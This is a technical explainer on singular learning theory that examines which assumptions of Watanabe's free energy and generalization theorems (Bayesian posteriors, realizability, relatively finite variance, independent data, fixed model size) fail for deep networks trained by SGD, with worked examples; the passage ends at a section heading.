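# Where deep learning breaks the assumptions of Watanabe's theorems in singular learning theory

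## What do Watanabe's theorems say, and what do they assume?

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings can produce the same probability distribution. Sumio Watanabe built the theory from the late 1990s onward with tools from algebraic geometry. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by half its number of parameters. In his theorems, Watanabe replaces this measure with the learning coefficient, which can be far smaller.

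Neural networks fall within the theory's class of models, and researchers now estimate learning coefficients of trained networks to compare their complexity. But Watanabe's theorems assume an idealized learner that keeps a whole probability distribution over parameters. They also assume that the data are independent draws from a single source, and that the amount of data grows without limit while the model stays the same size. Practitioners instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a single set of weights using gradients computed on small random batches of data. Whether the theorems carry over depends on how the proofs use each assumption.

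### Models, losses and posteriors

A statistical model is a family of probability densities $p(x|w)$, one for each parameter $w$ in a set $W$ of $d$-dimensional vectors. In a neural network $w$ is the list of all the weights, and the density is usually conditional on an input: the probability that an image classifier gives to each label, or a language model to each possible next word. The data $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ come from a true distribution $q$, which the learner does not know. On a single example $x$ the loss of a parameter is its negative log likelihood, $\ell(x, w) = -\log p(x|w)$, and two averages of this loss measure the fit:

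$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\,\ell(X, w), \qquad L_n(w) = \frac{\ell(X_1, w) + \cdots + \ell(X_n, w)}{n}.$$

The population loss $L$ is the expected negative log likelihood on fresh data. The empirical loss $L_n$ is the average negative log likelihood over the $n$ training examples. This is the usual training loss, which is cross-entropy for classifiers and language models and squared error (up to constants) for regression with Gaussian noise. $L(w)$ equals the entropy of $q$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the model, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. $q$ is realizable if some parameter makes this divergence zero. Whether or not $q$ is realizable, $w_0$ denotes a parameter that minimizes $L$, and $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ is the excess loss of $w$.

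A Bayesian learner starts from a prior density $\varphi(w)$ and weights each parameter by how well it accounts for the data, which gives a posterior density proportional to $\varphi(w)\exp(-nL_n(w))$. To predict a new example, the learner averages $p(x|w)$ over the posterior instead of choosing a single $w$. A Gibbs posterior multiplies the exponent by an inverse temperature $\beta$, so its density is proportional to $\varphi(w)\exp(-n\beta L_n(w))$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller $\beta$ spreads the distribution out.

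A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the distribution changes with a small step in each parameter direction. Near $w_0$, the population loss of a regular model is approximately quadratic, and with enough data the posterior is approximately Gaussian.

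Even a neural network with one input and one linear hidden unit is singular. Its output is $w_1 w_2 x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance one, so every pair of weights with the same product gives the same function. If the true output does not depend on $x$, the excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[x^2]\,w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is zero along both coordinate axes. These axes cross at the origin, so the loss near the origin is not shaped like a quadratic bowl. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews two decades of this work and lists deep networks, mixture models, matrix factorizations and Boltzmann machines among the singular models.

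### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much of parameter space is nearly optimal. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the parameters with $K(w) < \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero this volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ a positive rational number and $m$ a positive integer, the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to locate the smaller set.

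Comparing two losses on the square where $w_1$ and $w_2$ run from −1 to 1 shows what the exponent $\lambda$ measures. The first is $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, for which the set $K < \varepsilon$ is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and area $\pi\varepsilon$. So $\lambda = 1$, which is half the number of parameters, as in every regular model.

For $K = w_1^2 w_2^4$ the condition becomes $|w_1| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}/w_2^2$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, every $w_1$ satisfies this when $w_2 \le \varepsilon^{1/4}$, which contributes an area of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For larger $w_2$, integrating $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/w_2^2$ from $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to 1 adds $\varepsilon^{1/4} - \varepsilon^{1/2}$. The total area over all four quarters is $8\varepsilon^{1/4} - 4\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates for small $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$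 the disc covers about 0.008 percent of the square, and the set for $w_1^2 w_2^4$ covers 19 percent.

The multiplicity matters when two directions tie for the slowest rate. For $K = w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is the tiny network's $K$ up to a constant factor, the same calculation gives $4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. If the true slope were 1 instead of 0, the optimal weights would form a smooth hyperbola, and the near-optimal set would be a strip around it with width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The logarithm would then disappear, giving $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

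The learning coefficient therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a one-parameter model that mixes two functions, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$. Its learning coefficient is 1/2 when the true function is $f_1$ but 1/16 when it is $f_2$.

The learning coefficient is hard to compute exactly, and its true value is unknown for most networks in use. Mathematicians have derived it for some families of models, including linear networks of any depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that terminates with the exact value for any polynomial in two variables.

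### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data:

$$F_n = -\log \int_W \varphi(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i|w)\,dw.$$

Statisticians use it to choose between models, lower being better. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, states the expansion as follows:

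$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The last term is random but stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. In a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have used since 1978. In a singular model, the penalty for complexity is typically smaller. In one of Watanabe's examples, a network with three parameters has excess loss $(ab + c)^2 + a^2b^4$ and $\lambda = 3/4$, compared with $d/2 = 3/2$.

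The second theorem concerns prediction. Let $G_n$ be the generalization loss of the Bayesian learner, meaning the negative log likelihood that its posterior-averaged prediction earns on fresh data. Averaged over training sets,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The expected generalization loss after $n$ examples equals exactly $\mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n]$, which links the two results. Since $\log(n+1) - \log n$ is close to $1/n$, the term $\lambda \log n$ in the free energy becomes $\lambda/n$ in the loss. This argument is heuristic, because the bounded remainder could in principle change by more than $1/n$ between one $n$ and the next. Watanabe derives the result by computing posterior averages directly.

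The excess $\lambda/n$ applies to the averaged prediction, not to any single parameter. *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe 2018, first published in 2010) also derives the expected loss of one parameter drawn at random from the posterior. At $\beta = 1$ its excess is $(\lambda + \nu)/n$, where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the log likelihood varies across the posterior. At other temperatures the averaged prediction's excess also depends on $\nu$ and is $((\lambda - \nu)/\beta + \nu)/n$. For the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter that minimizes $L_n$, the excess depends on the maximum of a random process over the whole optimal set, and $\lambda$ does not appear in the formula.

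### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

Both theorems refer to the global minima of $L$ over all of $W$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) remarks that these are rarely accessible. Lau and colleagues therefore made the definition local. They consider a local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss and a closed ball around it in which no parameter has lower loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), $\lambda(w^*)$, is the exponent in the volume law when only parameters inside that ball are counted. A smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies volumes by bounded factors, so it does not change the exponent. Many older measures of a minimum's flatness lack this invariance.

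The free energy formula holds inside the ball with $\lambda(w^*)$ in place of $\lambda$, provided that the variance condition described in the next part also holds there and no other minimizer in the ball is more degenerate than $w^*$.

To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues sample weights near $w^*$ and measure how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

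The expectation is over a density proportional to $\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$. The Gaussian term, with strength $\gamma$, replaces the ball and keeps the samples near $w^*$.

The volume law explains why the mean rise in loss can be used to measure the exponent $\lambda$. If we ignore sampling noise and take $m = 1$, the excess loss $t$ under the Gibbs posterior has a density proportional to $t^{\lambda - 1}e^{-n\beta t}$. The first factor comes from the volume of parameters with excess loss near $t$, and the second is their weight. This is a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the result is exactly 1.

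Sampling noise is the reason for using $\beta = 1/\log n$ instead of $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 1$, the random error in $L_n$ is as large as the rise in loss. The smaller $\beta$ lets samples reach points of higher loss, where the rise is larger than the error. Watanabe proved that the posterior average of $nL_n$ at $\beta = 1/\log n$ equals $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n$ plus a random term of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. After division by $\log n$, the error in the estimate of $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

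Between that theorem and a number computed for a real network lie some further substitutions.

- The Gaussian term replaces the ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient it yields equals the LLC for suitable $\gamma$, and they leave the proof to future work. In a toy model with multiplicity 2, according to *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026), convergence to the limiting value is logarithmically slow and depends explicitly on the width of the Gaussian.
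- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added Gaussian noise, replaces exact sampling.
- The trained weights replace $w^*$, so the same data serve both to find the point and to measure around it. When $W$ is compact and the trained weights minimize the empirical loss exactly, this costs a bounded amount in $nL_n$, which division by $\log n$ removes in the limit.

### Where each assumption enters the proof

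Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, set out the hypotheses of the free energy theorem in one place. The parameter set $W$ is compact, and inequalities between analytic functions mark its boundary. The prior is a smooth positive function times an analytic one. The log density ratio

$$f(x, w) = \log \frac{p(x|w_0)}{p(x|w)}$$

is an analytic function of $w$ with finite moments under $q$. The model has relatively finite variance, and the data are independent draws from $q$. These conditions are sufficient and often stronger than necessary; Lau and colleagues note that most of them can give way case by case without loss of the main conclusions.

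The proof begins by subtracting $nL_n(w_0)$ from the free energy, which leaves $-\log \int \exp(-nK_n(w))\,\varphi(w)\,dw$. Here $K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)$ is the average of $f$ over the training data, and its mean is $K(w)$. Because $W$ is compact, $K_n$ differs from $K$ by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, uniformly over $W$. Regions where $K$ stays above a fixed positive level therefore contribute an exponentially small amount to the integral. Only the neighborhood of the optimal set matters, and the proof handles it in four steps.

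**Resolution of singularities.** The optimal set can have crossings, cusps and worse. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees new coordinates $u$, with $w = g(u)$, in which the excess loss is a plain product of even powers:

$$K(g(u)) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} u_j^{2k_j},$$

while the prior together with the volume distortion of the map becomes a positive function $b(u)$ times $|u_1^{h_1} \cdots u_d^{h_d}|$. From the exponents one reads off $\lambda$ as the smallest value of $(h_j + 1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and all patches, and $m$ as the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum in a single patch.

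The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ already has the right form. Its two ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so $\lambda = 1/4$, the smaller one. For the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1 u_2$ gives the loss $u_1^2(1 + u_2^2)$. The factor $1 + u_2^2$ is positive, so it doesn't affect $\lambda$. The substitution scales volume by $|u_1|$, so $k_1 = 1$, $h_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 2/2 = 1$, as before.

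Hironaka's theorem needs an analytic function, meaning one that equals a convergent power series near each point. For this reason, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) states its bounds for networks with real-analytic activation functions. Compactness ensures that finitely many patches cover the optimal set.

**Division of the log density ratio.** The average loss now has a simple form, but the proof must also control the sampling noise, which comes from $f$. Let $u^k$ denote the product $u_1^{k_1} \cdots u_d^{k_d}$, so that $K = u^{2k}$. Relatively finite variance, the condition that $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is at most a constant times $K$, makes $f$ vanish at least as fast as $u^k$ near the optimal set. Dividing by $u^k$ then gives $f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u)$ with $a$ analytic. The condition always holds when $q$ is realizable or when $L$ has a single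 minimum with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives.

**Convergence to a Gaussian process.** After the division, the empirical excess loss splits into a signal and a noise term:

$$K_n(g(u)) = u^{2k} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,u^k\,\xi_n(u), \qquad \xi_n(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{u^k - a(X_i, u)\right\}.$$

Each $\xi_n(u)$ is a normalized sum of independent terms with mean zero. In the original coordinates, the corresponding quantity would be zero divided by zero on the optimal set. By a central limit theorem for random functions, $\xi_n$ approaches a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. This step uses the assumptions that the data are independent draws from one distribution and that the moments are finite. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves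 a version of the free energy formula for data that are not identically distributed, with an analogue of the variance condition.

**A Laplace-type integral.** The remaining quantity is

$$\int \exp\left(-n u^{2k} + \sqrt{n}\,u^k\,\xi_n(u)\right) b(u)\,|u^h|\,du.$$

Let $t = n u^{2k}$. The exponent becomes $-t + \sqrt{t}\,\xi_n(u)$, up to the sign of $u^k$, and now depends on $n$ only through $\xi_n$, which has a limit. The integral also depends on $n$ through the volume of the thin shell where $u^{2k}$ is close to $t/n$. By the volume law, the shells together contribute $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ times a random quantity of order one. The negative logarithm of that product is $\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$, which completes the derivation.

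The last step relies on two basic assumptions that lists of technical conditions tend to omit. The first is that the learner is Bayesian, so the quantity of interest is an integral over all parameters. The second is that $n$ goes to infinity while the model stays fixed, along with every exponent $k_j$ and $h_j$. SGD does not compute this integral, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

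The table sets each assumption beside the training practice that most often departs from it.

| Assumption | What it buys | Typical practice that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact parameter set with an analytic boundary | Finitely many coordinate patches; uniform control of noise far from the optimum | Weights with no upper bound on their size |
| Prior that is positive at the optimum | A learning coefficient that depends on the loss alone | Random initialization in the place of a prior |
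| Log density ratio analytic in the weights | Resolution of singularities, and with it the volume law | ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero |
| Relatively finite variance | Division by $u^k$, so that noise fades along with the excess loss | Real data that no setting of the weights reproduces, fitted by a degenerate model |
| Independent draws from one distribution | The Gaussian process limit | Neighboring tokens in a text; a data mix that changes during training; reinforcement learning |
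| Parameters distributed as the Bayesian posterior | Free energy and generalization formulas that describe the actual learner | One run of SGD or a related optimizer |
| A minimum of the population loss as reference point | An excess loss that is never negative, so that $\lambda$ has a definition | Training that stops before the weights reach a minimum |
| $n$ to infinity with the model fixed | Dominance of the leading terms | Networks that grow along with their datasets |

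## What if no setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution?

Watanabe's first proofs assumed that $q$ is realizable, meaning that some parameter reproduces it. The lowest possible population loss, $L(w_0)$, then equals the entropy of $q$, written $S$ from here on. If $q$ is unrealizable, $L(w_0)$ is greater than $S$.

A network trained on text or images is almost certainly in the unrealizable case, though nobody can prove this without knowing $q$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ possible three-token sequences, and each can have its own distribution over the next token. That makes about $6 \times 10^{18}$ probabilities that can vary freely, far more than the number of weights in any network. A smooth family with fewer parameters than that has zero volume in the space of possible distributions, so the true distribution of language would belong to it only by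 coincidence. Most classifiers and language models also end in a softmax, which gives every label or token a positive probability. With finite weights, they therefore cannot assign probability one to a label that is certain, or zero to a continuation that never occurs.

In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) starts from the statisticians' maxim that all models are wrong. He treats the model and the prior as fictional candidates, proposed by someone who knows that the data come from some other, unknown distribution. He defines $\lambda$ using only the excess loss $L(w) - L(w_0)$ and the prior, so the definition makes sense whether or not $q$ is realizable.

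Experiments that check the theory often avoid this problem by generating data from one network, the teacher, and fitting another, the student, whose architecture can express the same function. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), Watanabe used a teacher with one hidden unit and a student with three. In one set of experiments in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues drew the teacher's weights from the PyTorch library's default random initialization.

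The paper on unknown information sources tests its formulas on realizable data. Watanabe fitted a product of two matrices, with inner dimension 6, to 200 noisy 8-by-8 matrices whose true mean had rank 2. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 24 in this case, while half the number of non-redundant parameters is 30. Over 200 trials, the generalization loss exceeded the entropy by 0.117 on average. The singular formula predicts $24/200 = 0.12$, and the classical one predicts $30/200 = 0.15$. This supports the theory for singular models that contain the true distribution, but does not test it for models that don't.

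### From one case to four

The proofs were worked out one case at a time. Here "regular" describes the data and model together. The distribution $q$ is regular for a model if $L$ has a single minimizer and its matrix of second derivatives is positive definite there. Otherwise, $q$ is singular for that model.

Classical statistics covers the case that is realizable and regular. Gideon Schwarz derived the free energy formula for it in 1978, and Levin, Tishby and Solla (1990) and Amari (1993) studied its learning curves. Watanabe then kept the assumption of realizability but dropped regularity. According to his 2012 paper, he derived the average free energy in 2001 and its behavior as a random variable in a 2009 book. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) relates the generalization loss in the singular, realizable case to quantities computable from the training data.

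*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) drops the assumption of realizability but keeps regularity. Watanabe's 2010 paper on learning curves drops both. Its proof replaces realizability with a condition called relatively finite variance, which some but not all unrealizable singular models meet.

Deep networks belong to this last case. Watanabe notes that a model too simple for its data is typically unrealizable and regular, while a redundant one is realizable and singular. But a large network can be redundant and still unable to reproduce the data distribution. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, whatever the data. Murfet and colleagues point out that the Fisher information matrix of a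 feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

### A Gaussian with the wrong variance

Unrealizability alone need not break the theory. In the regular case, Watanabe proved that the formulas keep their form, with

$$\lambda = \frac{d}{2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1}).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $w_0$, and $I$ is the average over data of the outer product of the log likelihood's gradient with itself. If the model is right, $I = J$ and so $\nu = \lambda = d/2$, but otherwise $I$ and $J$ generally differ, and so do $\nu$ and $\lambda$. The constant $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation, which despite its name also exists in regular models. At $\beta = 1$ it is half the limiting expected value of the functional variance $V$, which is the sum over training examples of the posterior variance of $\log p(X_i|w)$.

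A simple example is the Gaussian model $N(\mu, 1)$, in which only the mean $\mu$ is fitted, applied to data with variance $\sigma^2$. Unless $\sigma^2 = 1$, no choice of $\mu$ reproduces the data distribution. If the true mean is $\mu_0$, the excess loss is $K(\mu) = (\mu - \mu_0)^2/2$. The set where $K < \varepsilon$ is an interval of length $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for any $\sigma^2$. The gradient of the log likelihood at $\mu_0$ is $x - \mu_0$, and its variance is $I = \sigma^2$. The second derivative of $K$ is $J = 1$, so the singular fluctuation is $\nu = \sigma^2/2$.

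This example is simple enough to solve exactly. With a flat prior, the posterior for $\mu$ is Gaussian around the sample mean $\bar X$ with variance $1/n$, and the Bayesian prediction is $N(\bar X, 1 + 1/n)$. Writing $T_n$ for the average loss of this prediction on the training examples, and taking expectations over training sets, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0) + \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[G_n] - \mathbb{E}[T_n] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}.$$

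For large $n$ the excess over $L(w_0)$ is $1/(2n) = \lambda/n$. The variance $\sigma^2$ cancels because error in the sample mean raises the expected squared error on a fresh example by a factor of $1 + 1/n$, and the wider prediction divides it by the same factor.

The gap between training and generalization loss is approximately $\sigma^2/n = 2\nu/n$, and the variance does not cancel here. With 100 examples, the excess is 0.005 whatever the variance, but the gap is 0.0025 for $\sigma^2 = 1/4$, 0.0099 for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.040 for $\sigma^2 = 4$. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in all three cases, so it cannot determine the gap.

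A statistician can still estimate the gap without knowing $q$. In the example, the functional variance $V$ is about $\sigma^2$, and adding $V/n$ to the training loss corrects for the gap on average. This sum is the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). Watanabe showed that in the regular case $V$ agrees closely with the correction in Takeuchi's information criterion, which statisticians already used for maximum likelihood with wrong models. Takeuchi's correction requires inverting $J$, so it fails in singular models, but $V$ is still well defined there.

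The excess loss depends on $\nu$ when the learner does not average over the posterior. If it predicts with $N(\bar X, 1)$, using the single best-fitting mean, its expected excess loss is $\sigma^2/(2n)$, which is $\nu/n$ instead of $\lambda/n$. At $\sigma^2 = 4$ this is four times the Bayesian excess. Practitioners who train a network also keep one set of weights, so even in a regular model, misfit can make their excess loss differ from the $\lambda/n$ given by the learning coefficient.

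### What the learning coefficient leaves out

When the truth lies outside the model, the distance from the Bayesian prediction to the truth has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] - S = \left[L(w_0) - S\right] + \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The term $\lambda/n$ measures how far the learner still is from the best available model, and the bracket measures how far that model is from the truth. Only the first shrinks as $n$ grows. In the Gaussian example with normally distributed data and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the bracket is $(\sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2)/2 \approx 0.81$, about 160 times $\lambda/n$ at $n = 100$. For text and images the entropy $S$ is unknown, so we cannot tell from test loss alone how much of the remaining error is misfit, though it may well be most of it.

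This also affects comparisons of models by $\lambda$. If two models both contain the true distribution, $L_n(w_0)$ is the same for both, and the one with the smaller learning coefficient has the lower free energy once $n$ is large. If neither contains it, their minimum losses usually differ. The free energy multiplies that difference by $n$ but the difference in $\lambda$ only by $\log n$, so the model with the lower minimum loss eventually has the lower free energy. Suppose one model has a learning coefficient lower by 100 but a minimum loss higher by 0.001. Ignoring sampling noise, it has the lower free energy only up to about 1.4 million examples.

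### Does the bound λ ≤ d/2 need realizability?

Murfet and colleagues write that the learning coefficient of a singular model is at most $d/2$ "if realisability holds", citing Watanabe's 2009 book. The geometric bound holds even if no weights make $p(x|w)$ equal to $q$. It is enough that $L$ is analytic and reaches its minimum at a point $w_0$ in the interior of $W$, where the prior is positive. The gradient of $L$ vanishes at $w_0$, so in a small ball around it the excess loss satisfies $K(w) \le C\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ for some constant $C$. For small $\varepsilon$, the set $K < \varepsilon$ therefore contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon/C}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The near-optimal volume shrinks no faster than this, so $\lambda \le d/2$.

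A sharper bound holds if the matrix of second derivatives has rank $r < d$ at $w_0$. In suitable coordinates, the loss is quadratic in $r$ directions and grows at most like a fourth power in the others, because a cubic term would make $K$ negative on one side. The volume argument then gives $\lambda \le r/2 + (d-r)/4$, which is less than $d/2$. Watanabe's 2022 review also lists $\lambda < d/2$ for degenerate minima without requiring realizability. It shows that the assumption of a positive prior matters, because Jeffreys' prior, which is derived from the Fisher information, vanishes at singularities and gives singular models $\lambda \ge d/2$.

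The condition that the minimum lies in the interior also matters. If the same model $N(\mu, 1)$ is restricted to $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and the data have mean −1, the best available parameter is $\mu = 0$, and the excess loss is $\mu + \mu^2/2$, which rises linearly near 0. The parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ then form an interval of length close to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, twice $d/2$. This cannot happen in the realizable case, because the divergence from $q$ is already zero at the minimum and no density just beyond the boundary could do better. Watanabe's 2012 paper assumes an interior minimizer. A classifier whose loss keeps falling as its weights grow can violate that assumption if $W$ bounds the weights.

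So for an interior minimum, the inequality still holds even when no setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution. But whether the volume exponent still governs the free energy and the generalization loss in unrealizable singular models depends on the variance condition, and a bound on the exponent does not settle it.

### When different distributions tie for best

Watanabe's theorems also assume that all minimizers of $L$ give the same distribution. Watanabe notes that this holds whenever $q$ is realizable or regular. In the realizable case, this is because every minimizer reproduces $q$. The assumption can fail when $q$ is unrealizable, because two minimizers can give different distributions that are equally far from $q$.

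Nagayasu and Watanabe construct such a tie in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020). The true function on the interval from −2 to 2 is a symmetric plateau that slopes down to zero at both ends. The model is a single sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-(ax+b)})$, which can fit one slope but not both. The best fits are $(a, b) = (5.13, 7.71)$ and its mirror image $(-5.13, 7.71)$, which have equal population loss but make different predictions.

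A tie of this kind violates relatively finite variance. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two optima and $w_1$ is the reference, then $K(w_2) = 0$. The bound on $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ would then force their log density ratio to be zero everywhere, so the two distributions would be the same.

The two optima have the same population loss, but on any training set their total losses differ by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$. The posterior favors whichever optimum the sample happens to suit. For finitely many tied distributions, Nagayasu and Watanabe derive

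$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] = nL(w_0) - \kappa\sqrt{n} + \hat\lambda\log n - (\hat m - 1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat m$ average the coefficients of the different optima, weighted by how often each fits the sample best. With two optima, $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of $\log p(X|w_1) - \log p(X|w_2)$ divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. For large $n$ the new term outweighs $\hat\lambda \log n$. They simulated the sigmoid example with 100 to 600 data points, and the difference between the formula's leading terms and the measured free energy stayed at a constant order, as the theory predicts.

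If the generalization loss has an asymptotic expansion, they show that it begins $L(w_0) - \kappa/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is lower than the loss of any single parameter. The gain comes from training sets on which the posterior keeps substantial weight on both optima, because the average of two different distributions predicts better than either alone. Such sets occur with probability of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and integrating the gain over the posterior odds gives exactly $\kappa/(2\sqrt{n})$. Their explanation is that the posterior is free to choose the optimum nearer to the sample, but this choice cannot lower the expected loss, because both optima do equally well on fresh data. A single trained network cannot obtain the gain, since its population loss is never below $L(w_0)$.

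Exact ties require a symmetry in the data and would be rare in practice, but near ties have similar effects until the sample is large enough to distinguish the optima. If two optima differ in population loss by $\delta$, and their log likelihoods on one example differ with standard deviation $s$, sampling noise can make the worse one fit the data better until $n$ is well above $(s/\delta)^2$. For $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, $(s/\delta)^2$ is a million examples.

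When the tied optima are separate points, as in the sigmoid example, the local learning coefficient still works, because a small enough ball around one optimum contains only one optimal distribution and the local free energy formula holds there. The tied optima can also form a continuous family. Suppose the model is a two-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance whose mean must lie on the unit circle, and the data come from the same Gaussian centered at the origin. Every point on the circle is then equally good, so $K$ is zero everywhere and the volume exponent is 0. But the posterior concentrates in the direction of the sample mean, and the free energy contains a term of order $-\sqrt{n}$ followed by $\frac{1}{4}\log n$. Neither term can be derived from the volume law, even in a small neighborhood of one point.

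## What is the relatively finite variance condition, and when does it fail?

The circle of tied optima breaks the theory because moving around it changes the model's predictions without changing the population loss. A model with a single optimum can have a milder form of the same problem, in which the loss does rise as the predictions change, but too slowly. Relatively finite variance excludes both. As before, $f(x, w) = \log\,[p(x|w_0)/p(x|w)]$ is the log density ratio between the best distribution in the model and a nearby one, and its mean under $q$ is the excess loss $K(w)$. The condition states that there are positive constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

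$$\mathbb{E}[f(X, w)^2] \le C\,\mathbb{E}[f(X, w)] \quad \text{whenever } K(w) \le \varepsilon.$$

Watanabe's 2012 paper imposes the inequality only near the optimal set, as here. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for algorithms that sample from local posteriors, imposes it on the whole parameter set. On a compact set the two versions are equivalent because, away from the optimal set, $K$ has a positive lower bound and the second moment has a finite upper bound.

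### Signal, noise and the rate of learning

Over $n$ examples, the total excess loss of a parameter $w$ has mean $nK(w)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}f}$. The mean is the signal that $w$ is worse than $w_0$, and the standard deviation is the noise. Near the optimum, the variance of $f$ nearly equals its second moment, since they differ by $K^2$. Under the condition, the noise is then at most $\sqrt{CnK}$, so the signal exceeds it once $nK$ is larger than $C$. The posterior then concentrates where $K$ is of order $1/n$.

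Suppose instead that the variance shrinks like $K^\theta$ for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The noise is then of order $\sqrt{n}K^{\theta/2}$, and it matches the signal when

$$K \approx n^{-1/(2-\theta)}, \qquad nK \approx n^{(1-\theta)/(2-\theta)}.$$

The first expression limits how far from optimal the noise can push the learner, and the second gives the size of the resulting term in the free energy. For $\theta = 1$ they are $1/n$ and a constant, as in Watanabe's theorems. For $\theta = 1/2$ they are $n^{-2/3}$ and $n^{1/3}$, and for $\theta = 0$ they are $n^{-1/2}$ and $\sqrt{n}$. Nagayasu and Watanabe also found the order $\sqrt{n}$ for tied optima, and they predict that no violation of the condition produces a larger effect. This is plausible on a compact set, because sampling noise moves the total loss of any parameter by at most order $\sqrt{n}$.

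### Why the condition permits division by $u^k$

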